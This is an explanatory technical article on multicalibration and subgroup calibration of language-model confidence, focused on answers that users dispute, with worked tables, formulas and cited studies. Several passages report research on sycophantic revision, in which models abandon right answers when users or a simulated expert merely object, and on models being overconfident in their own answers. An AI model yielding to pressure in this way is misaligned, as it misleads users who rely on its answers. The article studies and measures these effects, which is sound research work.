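# Multicalibration and subgroup calibration guarantees for answers that users dispute

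## What it means for confidence to be calibrated on disputed answers

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's confidence in its predictions and how often they come true. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on 60% of the days for which it forecast a 60% chance. The idea is old in the study of forecasting, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) credits its mathematical form to Murphy and Epstein in 1967 and Dawid in 1982. It became a practical concern in machine learning when *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that these networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated.

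Large language models can attach a probability to each answer they give, and users sometimes dispute those answers. A model can be right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence, as ordinary calibration requires, and still be right far less often on the answers that users dispute.

### Confidence and its errors

The input X is everything available before the user replies: the question, any earlier conversation and the model's answer. Correctness, Y, equals 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence f(X) is the probability the system assigns to the answer being right. Dispute, C, equals 1 if the user's reply doubts, rejects or contradicts the answer, and 0 otherwise. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) applied a similar working definition of pushback to real conversations, counting even "are you sure?"

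C records only that the user disputed the answer. The user's reply may also contain an argument or a document, which changes what the model should do. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer when the user merely objects from correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence.

It may look odd to count the answer as part of the input. The convention comes from Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, whose X is a prompt together with the model's completion. They also point out an awkward feature of "the probability that this answer is right". Once the question and answer are fixed, the answer may simply be right or wrong, which leaves a probability of 1 or 0, and nobody can learn that value for every possible pair. Calibration gets round this by pooling all the answers that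 receive the same confidence:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v, for every confidence level v that the system uses.

Confidence is calibrated if, among answers given confidence v, a share v are right. This constrains the pool of answers but doesn't determine whether any individual answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

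Calibration is still worth having because it lets people take a probability at face value when they make a decision. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9. A person who knew the true chance of rain would take the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule.

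Real systems miss the equation by some margin. The usual measure of the miss is expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average distance between the confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence:

ECE = E[ | P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X) | ].

To estimate it, researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

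ECE ≈ Σ (n_m / N) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. The result depends on where one draws the bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, and the choice rarely comes with a justification.

The number f can come from the probabilities a model assigns to the words it produces, from a percentage it states when asked, or from its hedging and refusals. Users mostly see only the text, not the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals can disagree, so a model may be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

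Current models range from good to poor at stating their confidence. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers in one test condition a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were right, a gap of almost 16 points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Lower scores are better, and the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Two models beat the human tester, and scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

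The answer under dispute is always the model's own, so a known bias applies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models put more confidence in an answer presented as theirs than in one presented as the user's, whether or not it is right. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user to as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. Developers publish little that would help, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model releases.

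### A thousand answers at 90%

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Suppose also, for illustration, that users dispute 2% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 18 | 40 | 58 | 31% |
| Not disputed | 882 | 60 | 942 | 94% |
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

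Users dispute 58 of the 1,000 answers, and only 18 of those 58 are right. The reported 90% confidence is therefore 59 points too high on the disputed answers, while it is a little under 4 points too low on the other 942. Weighted by the number of answers in each group, the two errors cancel exactly. The standard check, expected calibration error (ECE) over all 1,000 answers, is therefore zero and does not reveal either error.

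The size of the gap depends on how selectively users dispute. If users had disputed right and wrong answers at the same rate, about 52 of the 58 disputed answers would have been right, and 90% confidence would still have been accurate for them. Real users may be much less selective than those in the example. In Huang's sample, users who replied after the assistant had just contradicted them pushed back on 19.3% of the positions that an AI judge rated correct and 23.8% of those it rated incorrect.

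### Three probabilities

It is easy to slide between three different quantities in this setting:

- the chance that the first answer is right, judged before any reply, which is 90% in the example;
- the chance that the first answer is right given that the user disputes it, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = 0.9, C = 1), which is 31%;
- the chance that a second answer, given after the dispute, is right, which depends on how the model revises and which the table leaves open.

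The decision to hold or revise an answer should rest on the 31% figure, because it comes up only after a dispute. On a yes-or-no question, a system that acted on its original 90% confidence would keep its answer in all 58 cases and be right in 18, while one that switched every time would be right in 40. Switching would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, but that alone does not make it a mistake. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on which answer turns out to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* treats human self-doubt similarly, comparing a belief to a thermometer reading, which deserves only as much trust as the thermometer. A system's confidence in an answer that a user has just disputed may likewise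 be too high.

Knowing that an answer is probably wrong does not supply a better one. A model that revises its answer can replace a right answer with a wrong one or, outside yes-or-no questions, one wrong answer with another. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points because about 89% of its original answers were right, so it lost 159 right answers and gained 122.

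In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) state that revising yes-or-no decisions raises accuracy only when the model reverses its wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as its right ones, where a is the share of first answers that are right. At 90% accuracy, that means more than nine times as often. They then had a second assistant, described as an expert, contradict every first answer. Accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 points in all five models in the main test. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models in a smaller test, exceeded the threshold.

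Every answer in that experiment was contradicted, so a contradiction carried no information about correctness, and the chance that a disputed answer was right equalled the chance that any answer was right. When users dispute answers selectively, these two probabilities differ, and the threshold changes. In the example, 18 of the disputed answers are right and 40 are wrong, so the same condition gives a threshold of 18/40, or 0.45. A model could reverse right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones and still improve its overall accuracy. Whether a habit of revising helps or harms therefore depends a good deal on who disputes answers and when, which a test that disputes every answer cannot show.

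### Why disputes make an awkward group

As the table shows, an average can hide opposite errors in its parts. Detommaso and colleagues describe a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, yet can be perfectly calibrated over the two subjects together. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease risk score that may be calibrated across the population but badly miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much. A doctor would be unwise to rely on the score for those patients.

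The usual remedy is to require calibration within groups of cases as well as across all cases. A group is a set of cases picked out by a computable rule, and groups may overlap. For example, a question can be both about mathematics and at high-school level. Multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection at once. Disputed answers seem an obvious group to include.

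Disputed answers differ from the other candidate subgroups because a dispute happens after the system has stated its confidence. The system can read a question's topic or a patient's history beforehand and adjust its confidence to suit. A dispute also depends on the user. For example, two people might ask about a drug dose in the same words and receive the same answer at 90% confidence, and one of them, a pharmacist, disputes it while the other does not. If neither has mentioned an occupation, the input X is identical in the two conversations, and so is the confidence f(X). No confidence computed from the input can therefore be 31% for the pharmacist and 94% for the other user. At best, the system can predict from the input that an answer of this kind is likely to be disputed.

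Nobody appears to have published a test of multicalibration on answers that real users disputed, so the evidence for any approach has to come from theorems and from experiments on closely related problems. Designers have four options. They can predict from the input which answers users will probably dispute, and correct the system's confidence in those answers in advance. They can rely on ordinary calibration, on the view that a good confidence score already reflects the information in the input and a dispute adds none. They can recalibrate after a dispute, treating the user's reply as new evidence. Or they can accept that some disputes are unpredictable and prove a bound on how wrong the confidence can be when those disputes occur.

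## How multicalibration works

Correcting confidence in advance on answers that users will probably dispute requires a way to calibrate many overlapping groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration as such a method in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They were concerned with fairness in decisions such as lending, parole and medical treatment.

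The main example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. Suppose members of a disadvantaged community repay less often on average. A learning algorithm built to maximise the bank's returns may concentrate on everyone else, where there is more to gain, and give every member of the community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community, yet the bank still turns away the members who would have repaid. Earlier fairness work required calibration within a few large groups, such as those defined by race or sex. That doesn't help here, because the people who lose out are a subgroup of the community.

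### Groups that a rule can pick out

Nobody can achieve calibration on every possible subgroup from a limited sample, though it would solve the problem. A subgroup can be as small as one person, so the predictor would have to output each person's true probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead require calibration on "computationally identifiable" groups. The designer chooses a class of rules, such as all combinations of four attributes or all decision trees up to a certain depth, and the predictor must be calibrated on every sufficiently large group that some rule in the class picks out. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover groups outside the class.

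The rules can use only what is known when the prediction is made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, matching the forecasts. The mayor of A might still complain that the forecaster predicted a much higher chance of rain on A's dry days than on B's. But nobody could have told A's dry days from its wet ones beforehand, and they conclude that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can only be identified afterwards.

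Multicalibration requires the system to be able to tell, when it answers, which groups the answer belongs to. Detommaso and colleagues state this condition for language models. Disputed answers don't meet it, because users dispute an answer only after seeing it, but answers that a rule flags in advance as likely to be disputed do. Detommaso and colleagues also allow groups based on information about the user, which could include an occupation that the user has mentioned.

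### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let g(X) equal 1 if an answer belongs to a group and 0 if it does not, and let G be the collection of groups. Confidence is multiaccurate if it is right on average within every group:

E[Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1] = 0, for every g in G.

It is multicalibrated if it is right at every confidence level within every group:

E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = v, g(X) = 1] = 0 for every group g in G and every level v that occurs in that group.

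Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is the set of all answers.

Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, because if the average error is zero at every confidence level, it is also zero overall. But multiaccuracy does not imply multicalibration. Suppose a group contains 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, and 70 of each hundred are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the group passes the test for multiaccuracy. But a user who sees 90% beside an answer is relying on a number 20 points too high. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who call the weaker property "multi-AE" (for "accurate in expectation"), give a more extreme example in which everyone in a group has a 50% chance of a good outcome, but the predictor assigns half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0.

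Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration. Detommaso and colleagues achieve it with a single regression, which adds a constant λ_g to the confidence of every answer in group g and chooses all the constants together to minimise the mean squared error. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each λ_g is zero. That derivative is −2E[g(X)(Y − f(X))], where f is now the adjusted confidence, so f satisfies the multiaccuracy condition for each group g.

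Gopalan and Hu explain multicalibration more intuitively by comparing the real record of right and wrong answers with a simulated one. In the simulation, a weighted coin toss decides whether each answer counts as right, so an answer at 80% confidence is right with probability 0.8. If the confidence is multicalibrated, an observer who sees only whether an answer belongs to a given group, its confidence and its outcome cannot tell the two records apart.

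Real systems can only meet these conditions approximately. Detommaso and colleagues set a tolerance α and require, for every group,

Σ_v P(f(X) = v, g(X) = 1) × (bias at level v in the group)² < α,

where the bias is accuracy minus confidence. The weighting by size makes the condition lenient towards small groups. With α = 0.001, for instance, a group containing 1% of the answers can be off by as much as 31 points and still pass. The 2017 definition is stricter. It allows a bias of at most α on all but a fraction α of each group, whatever the group's size, though the learning guarantees cover only groups above a minimum share of the population. The choice matters for disputes if they are rare.

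### The patching algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration by repeatedly correcting whichever predictions are off. The variant in Detommaso and colleagues works as follows:

1. Round every confidence to the nearest point on the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, where m is 1/α rounded up.
2. Divide each group into cells, one for each confidence level. For each cell, compute its share p of all answers and its bias d.
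3. Add up p × d² over the cells of each group. If no group's total exceeds α, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest p × d², add d to the confidence of every answer in it, round to the grid again and go back to step 2.

In an invented example, 1,000 answers all have 0.80 confidence, and 800 of them are right, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. A rule flags 200 of the answers as likely to be disputed, and 130 of those are right. Of the other 800 answers, 670 are right. The two groups in the collection are all the answers and the flagged answers.

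The flagged answers are right 65% of the time, so their bias is −0.15 and p × d² is 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. The algorithm lowers their confidence from 0.80 to 0.65. The other 800 answers still have a confidence of 0.80 but are right 83.75% of the time, so a second patch raises their confidence to 0.8375.

| | Answers | Right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Cut in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
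| Flagged | 200 | 130 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.0045 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 670 | 0.80 | 0.8375 | 0.0011 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 on average | 0.0056 |

Mean squared error falls from 0.1600 to 0.1544, ignoring rounding to the grid. The patches depend only on the rule's flags and on which answers were right, not on whether any user later disputed an answer.

The improvement looks small for a correction of 15 points on a fifth of the answers, so α has to be small too: the algorithm makes the first patch only if α is below 0.0045. Setting α = 0.01 sounds strict, but it would leave the flagged answers at 0.80.

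### Why the algorithm stops

The proof that the patching ends rests on squared error. Every answer in a cell has the same confidence v, and the cell's accuracy is v + d. Within the cell, the squared error after the patch is

E[(Y − v − d)²] = E[(Y − v)²] − 2d × E[Y − v] + d² = E[(Y − v)²] − d²,

because E[Y − v] = d. The cell makes up a share p of all answers and nothing outside it changes, so the overall mean squared error falls by p × d². It starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0.

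If 1/α is a whole number, the algorithm runs for fewer than 4/α² rounds. It continues only while some group's total exceeds α. That total has at most 1/α + 1 terms, so the largest term exceeds α²/(1 + α), which is at least α²/2. Rounding then moves the cell's confidence at most α/2 away from its observed accuracy, which adds at most α²/4 back to the squared error. Each round therefore cuts squared error by more than α²/4, which gives the bound. Detommaso and colleagues state the same bound and refer readers to Roth's lecture notes, *Uncertain*, for a proof.

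The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups or on how good the original confidence was. It is also very pessimistic. With α = 0.001, it allows almost four million rounds, while the example above needs two.

The same argument shows why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose squared error exceeds that of the best in the set by less than 6α. They contrast this with fairness rules that equalise error rates between groups, which can conflict with accurate prediction.

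The search for the worst cell takes the most computation. A computer can easily check fifty groups in every round, but not every decision tree of depth ten. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration over a class of rules is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that correlates at least slightly with noisy labels whenever some rule in the class correlates with them well. No fast general method for this task is known, and there are cryptographic reasons to doubt that one exists.

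### Overlapping groups

When groups overlap, a patch that helps one can harm another, so a designer cannot correct each one separately. Suppose 50 of the 200 flagged answers are about mathematics and 40 of those 50 are right. Their original confidence of 0.80 was accurate, and the patch wrongly lowered it to 0.65. If mathematics is also in the collection, its answers at 0.65 now form a cell with a bias of +0.15, and a later round moves them back to 0.80.

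The other 150 flagged answers stay at 0.65, although 90 of them (60%) are right. For that cell, p × d² is only 0.0004, so a tolerance of 0.001 would leave the 5-point error uncorrected.

Each patch lowers squared error, so the patches can't undo one another forever. The guarantee doesn't automatically cover the overlap between two groups, so a designer who cares about flagged mathematics answers should add them to the collection as a group.

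### Small cells and overfitting

The proof assumes that each cell's accuracy is known, but in practice it is estimated from a sample. If answers have an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy of 200 of them has a standard error of about 3 points. For ten answers it is about 13 points, so a patch to a ten-answer cell may mostly add noise to the confidence. The problem compounds because every patch changes the cells the algorithm picks from next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limited this with a technique from differential privacy, a field concerned with protecting personal data. Their algorithm checks its current estimate for a cell and gets a corrected figure only if the estimate is clearly off.

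Detommaso and colleagues use simpler remedies:

- They use larger cells, containing all answers in a group with confidence at most v, or at least v, instead of exactly v.
- They replace the constant shift with a linear adjustment on the log-odds scale, which suits cells that contain a range of confidences.
- They hold back some data and stop when squared error on it no longer falls.
- They also stop if the cell due for patching contains too small a share of the answers.

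In their tests on language models, the basic algorithm overfitted and the version with these changes did better.

The guarantee that patching can only improve accuracy therefore applies only to the data used for patching, and accuracy on new answers may fall. In simulations, Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, found that using more groups and finer confidence levels improved calibration but could slightly raise overall prediction error when it split the data into many small cells. Cross-validation worked well for deciding when to stop. Stopping when the error on held-back data no longer improved worked slightly less well, because monitoring that error uses up data.

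### Measuring multicalibration error

Researchers measure the remaining error in several ways, and the results aren't comparable. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, extend expected calibration error (ECE) to groups. For each group, they multiply the absolute bias at each confidence level by the share of all answers that are in the group and at that level, then add up the results. They report the largest total across the groups.

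A tiny change in the predictions can change ECE a great deal, a known weakness that Gopalan and Hu describe. If every answer at 60% confidence instead received a very slightly different confidence, each confidence level would contain a single answer, either right or wrong, and the measured error would jump. Binning avoids this, but the result then depends on how the bins are chosen.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, measure calibration error without bins. They sort a group's answers by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence. The gap between the total's highest and lowest points, divided by the size of the group, is the largest accumulated error over any range of confidence. They then divide this by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated group of that size, rescale so that the whole population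 has a weight of 1, and report the result for the worst group. Without the adjustment for chance, the measure was noisy in their experiments, because small groups can look badly calibrated by chance.

The flagged group from the example, which has a share p = 0.2 and a bias of 15 points before any patch, shows how much the choice matters. In the last row, the group's 200 tied answers count as a single step in the running total.

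| Measure | Formula for this group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bias within the group (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues) | \|d\| | 0.15 |
| Noise-adjusted running total (Guy and colleagues) | √p × \|d\| | 0.067 |
| Group-weighted ECE (Collina and colleagues) | p × \|d\| | 0.03 |
| Group-weighted squared error (Detommaso and colleagues) | p × d² | 0.0045 |

A reported multicalibration error of 0.03 could be a minor flaw or a serious one, depending on the formula used to calculate it and the size of the group.

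### Convergence and sample size

Some newer methods don't need a list of groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Perini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in use at web scale. In each round, it trains small decision trees on the remaining errors, with the current prediction as an extra input. The trees can split on both the features and the prediction, so they can find badly calibrated cells that nobody specified. Tax and colleagues showed that the training loss never rises from one round to the next, but not that the multicalibration error shrinks to zero.

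Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, supplied the missing proof that the lowest error reached on the training data within T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, provided each round fits its trees accurately enough. Their bound on the error for new data is much weaker. The bound shrinks with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 64 times as much data, though they don't claim that this is the best possible rate. In their experiments on five standard datasets, the error on held-out data typically fell and then rose again, by up to about a third on the smaller ones. When the method ran without rescaling its updates, held-out error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 records, and at around six rounds on the two with more than 20,000.

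Ye and Li address a related worry, that an algorithm might stop because its predictions look calibrated on the sample when they aren't calibrated on the wider population. They prove that, with enough data, the true error at the stopping point is at most a constant multiple of the chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that each search finds a correction at least a fixed fraction as good as the best one available.

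Collina and colleagues showed that, in general, multicalibration needs on the order of 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the group-weighted ECE down to ε, and that no method can do better. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, multicalibration needs 8,000 examples and ordinary calibration 400. The 2017 algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, grows as 1/ε⁷, which would be more than a billion examples at that ε.

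The method that achieves 1/ε³ is randomised, so it could give the same answer different confidences at different times, which would be awkward in a product. Noarov and Roth (2026) study the deterministic version in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*.

Adding groups takes comparatively little extra data, since the required sample grows only with the logarithm of their number. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds the same logarithmic dependence for a broader class of predicted quantities. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the rate drops back to 1/ε², because k groups divide the answers into at most 2^k membership patterns and the learner can use the observed accuracy for each pattern. A designer with one rule for likely disputes and three topic groups would need to estimate accuracy for at most 16 patterns.

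## Predicting which answers will be disputed and correcting them in advance

A designer who writes a rule to predict disputes has to assume that users don't object at random. They may object more often, for instance, when an answer contradicts a popular belief or gives a figure that looks too large. A program can check the question and answer for such features before the user replies. If the designer defines groups by these features, multicalibration corrects the confidence of the answers in them before anybody objects.

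Correcting confidence in advance has two advantages over waiting for a dispute. It helps users who never object, including those who should have. And because the system sets its confidence before the user replies, users can't lower it by insisting that the answer is wrong. The theory behind the approach is strong where disputes are predictable enough, but whether they are is an empirical question.

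### Building groups for text

Text has no columns that a rule can refer to directly, unlike a bank's records, which have columns for age and income. Detommaso and colleagues therefore had to construct their groups, by clustering and by annotation.

To cluthe questions into groups, they used an encoder to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compressed each embedding to 20 numbers and added the language model's score for its answer. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters, and chose the number of clusters using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. Questions in the same cluster therefore resemble each other in subject and in how likely the language model is to answer them correctly. Other encoders and compression methods led to similar conclusions.

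They propose annotating prompts by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it is ambiguous. In the experiments, they had a model draft 23 overlapping categories and then choose the most likely ones for each question. Two of the categories, "Common Misconceptions" and "Controversial and Sensitive Topics", are closely related to disputes.

People can understand annotated groups and easily add new ones, but each annotation takes another model call while the user waits, and its quality depends on the model. Both annotated groups and clusters help only if they are related to the errors the designer wants to correct. For example, a cluster of geometry questions may improve overall calibration but do nothing for disputed answers if users rarely dispute answers about geometry.

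Newer methods leave more of the work of finding groups to the algorithm. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that judge which of two answers is better, and looks for groups in a numerical representation of the text. It proves that this limits any bias that a rule can recover from that representation. On five benchmark datasets, the method reduced known biases and improved the judges' performance. With *MCGrad*, a designer could include the predicted chance of a dispute as a feature.

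### A group for likely disputes

None of these studies built a group for disputes, but the annotation method extends easily to one. The designer adds a question such as "Would many users reject this answer?" and sets g(X) = 1 when the model outputs yes. The system can run this check as soon as it has produced the answer. The designer can instead train a classifier on past conversations and flag every answer whose predicted chance of dispute exceeds some threshold. Both methods give a proxy group for the true group of disputed answers.

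The classifier can be trained on conversations that are separate from the marked answers used for patching, and these conversations don't need to be marked for correctness. This helps because checking whether an answer is right usually takes more work than recording how a user replied to it.

A single flag can be too crude, though. Users may reject an answer because it is wrong or because it contradicts a mistaken belief they hold. Suppose the system flags 100 answers that correct common misconceptions and 100 calculations, all at 75% confidence. Suppose also that users dispute right and wrong answers equally often within each group.

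| Flagged answers | Number | Right | Chance of dispute | Disputed | Disputed and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 100 | 90 | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| Calculations | 100 | 60 | 40% | 40 | 24 |
| All flagged | 200 | 150 | 25% | 50 | 33 |

At 75% confidence, the flagged group is perfectly calibrated, since 150 of its 200 answers are right. But only 33 of the 50 disputed answers (66%) are right, so 75% confidence is 9 points too high for them. Users dispute the calculations four times as often as the misconceptions, and a yes-or-no flag does not record that difference.

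### Weighting answers by their chance of dispute

The remedy is to replace the flag with the dispute propensity, e(X) = P(C = 1 | X), which is the probability that a user will dispute the answer, given only the input. The designer then requires the errors to average zero when each answer counts in proportion to its propensity:

E[e(X) × (Y − f(X))] = 0.

In the example, the weighted errors add up to 100 × 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.75) + 100 × 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −4.5. Dividing by the 50 disputed answers gives −0.09, which is the 9-point error that the flag missed. If the system gives one confidence to all the misconceptions and one to all the calculations, only the correct values, 90% for misconceptions and 60% for calculations, satisfy both this condition and the ordinary one for the flagged group.

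The weighted condition uses no information about which answers users actually disputed, so it may seem surprising that it controls the error on them. The reason is a short piece of algebra. The total error on disputed answers is the average of C × (Y − f(X)), because C is 0 for all the others. Averaging first over cases with the same input gives

E[C × (Y − f(X))] = E[ E[C × (Y − f(X)) | X] ]

= E[ E[C | X] × E[Y − f(X) | X] ]

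= E[ e(X) × (Y − f(X)) ].

The second line splits the average of a product into a product of averages. That step is valid if C and Y are independent once X is known, and this assumption is called ignorability:

P(Y = 1 | X, C = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X).

In words, once the input is known, also knowing that a user disputed the answer doesn't help predict whether it is right. Users can still dispute wrong answers more often than right ones overall, as they do in the table, as long as the input accounts for the whole difference.

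Dividing the total error by P(C = 1) gives the average error on disputed answers, so if the weighted condition holds to within a tolerance α, that average is at most α / P(C = 1). For example, if α = 0.001 and users dispute 5.8% of answers, average confidence on disputed answers is within 1.7 percentage points of their accuracy.

This guarantee covers only the average. To get calibration at each confidence level among disputed answers, the designer also needs one weight per level, equal to e(X) at that level and zero elsewhere. The same algebra then applies at each level.

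### Universal adaptability

Nobody knows e(X) exactly, and it may change as users change. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) solved a version of this problem that arises in medicine and survey research. A researcher has data from one hospital (the source) and wants to estimate an average outcome at other hospitals (the targets), where the patients differ. The established method is to reweight the source data so that types of patients who are more common at the target count for more. Each patient's weight equals the odds that a patient with those characteristics comes from the target rather than the source. The researcher has to estimate new weights for every target.

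Kim and colleagues asked for a single predictor, learned from the source alone, that would do about as well as reweighting on any target. They called a predictor with this property universally adaptable. Their method is to choose a whole class of plausible weights in advance and require

| E[c(X) × (Y − f(X))] | ≤ α for every weight c in the class,

with the average taken over the source. This is multiaccuracy with weights in place of groups. They call it multicalibration, while noting that it is the weaker of the two variants and that it is enough for their result. They proved that the predictor's error on a target exceeds that of reweighting by at most α plus a misspecification error, which measures how far the true weight is from a weight in the class.

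For disputes, the source is the set of all answers and the target is the set of disputed ones. The true weight is w(X) = e(X) / P(C = 1), so if users dispute 5.8% of answers overall, an answer with a 20% chance of dispute gets a weight of about 3.4. A direct bound follows from the fact that Y − f(X) never exceeds 1 in size:

| average error on disputed answers | ≤ α + E| w(X) − c(X) |,

for any c in the class. The second term is zero if the true weight is in the class. Kim and colleagues need ignorability for the same reason as before. They assume that, once a person's characteristics are known, the outcome has the same distribution in the source and the target. Without that, reweighting the source would not reproduce the target's average outcome, and a predictor that matched the reweighted source would be matching the wrong number.

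The guarantee covers every weight in the class at once, so the designer doesn't have to know which one is true. *Multi-CATE* (2024), which uses the idea to estimate the effects of medical and other treatments, notes that much earlier work assumed the shift was known when the estimate was made. This matters for disputes because correcting the confidence may itself change who objects, since a user who sees 60% beside a calculation may react differently from one who sees 75%. The guarantee still holds as long as the new propensities to object also correspond to a weight in the class.

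Kim and colleagues tested the method on the 15-year death rate of US adults. Their source was a health survey of about 20,000 people in which 27.7% died, and their target was another survey of similar size in which 17.6% died. Using the source's rate for the target gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting cut the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees) to 1.1, and a multicalibrated forest to 0.5. The multicalibrated forest was more accurate than the ordinary one in eleven of twelve groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. The exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom its error was 2.2 points and the ordinary forest's was 0.5. Reweighting was more accurate than the multicalibrated forest for some groups, such as people aged 18 to 24.

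A harder test shows that performance can depend heavily on the class of weights. Using online interviews about voting in the 2014 US midterm elections, Kim and colleagues created artificial target populations and made them progressively less like the source. Some shifts followed a smooth formula and others followed a decision tree. A forest multicalibrated with a linear method kept its error low. A forest multicalibrated with decision trees did well when the shift followed a tree but made considerable errors when it followed the smooth formula. A designer who expects disputes to depend on a few yes-or-no features could use trees. However, shallow trees may be a bad approximation if the chance of dispute rises gradually, for example as answers become more surprising.

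Later work extends the guarantee beyond averages. *HappyMap* (2023) uses a generalised form of multicalibration to make predictions and quantify uncertainty on unseen populations. Ye and Li prove that, under suitable conditions, a predictor multicalibrated on the source population stays approximately multicalibrated on the target population.

### Evidence from estimating prevalence

The share of disputed answers that are right is a prevalence, the proportion of a population that belongs to some category. Researchers often estimate prevalence with a classifier, then correct for its known error rates. Linder, Leeper and colleagues show in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (2026) that this correction fails when the mix of cases changes, because the error rates change too. They prove that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate under such a change, and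 that standard calibration is not.

In a simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to unbiased. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias on two real problems: estimating employment in different US states from census survey data, and classifying political texts from four countries with a language model.

This is the nearest experimental support for correcting disputed answers in advance, particularly the part that used a language model. But states and countries are populations that researchers can name beforehand, and moving from one to another is a milder change than selecting the answers that users reject. Linder and colleagues also caution that the labelled data should cover the main features on which target populations may differ. If users mostly dispute medical answers, a sample of checked answers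 that contains little about medicine would be a poor basis for correcting confidence.

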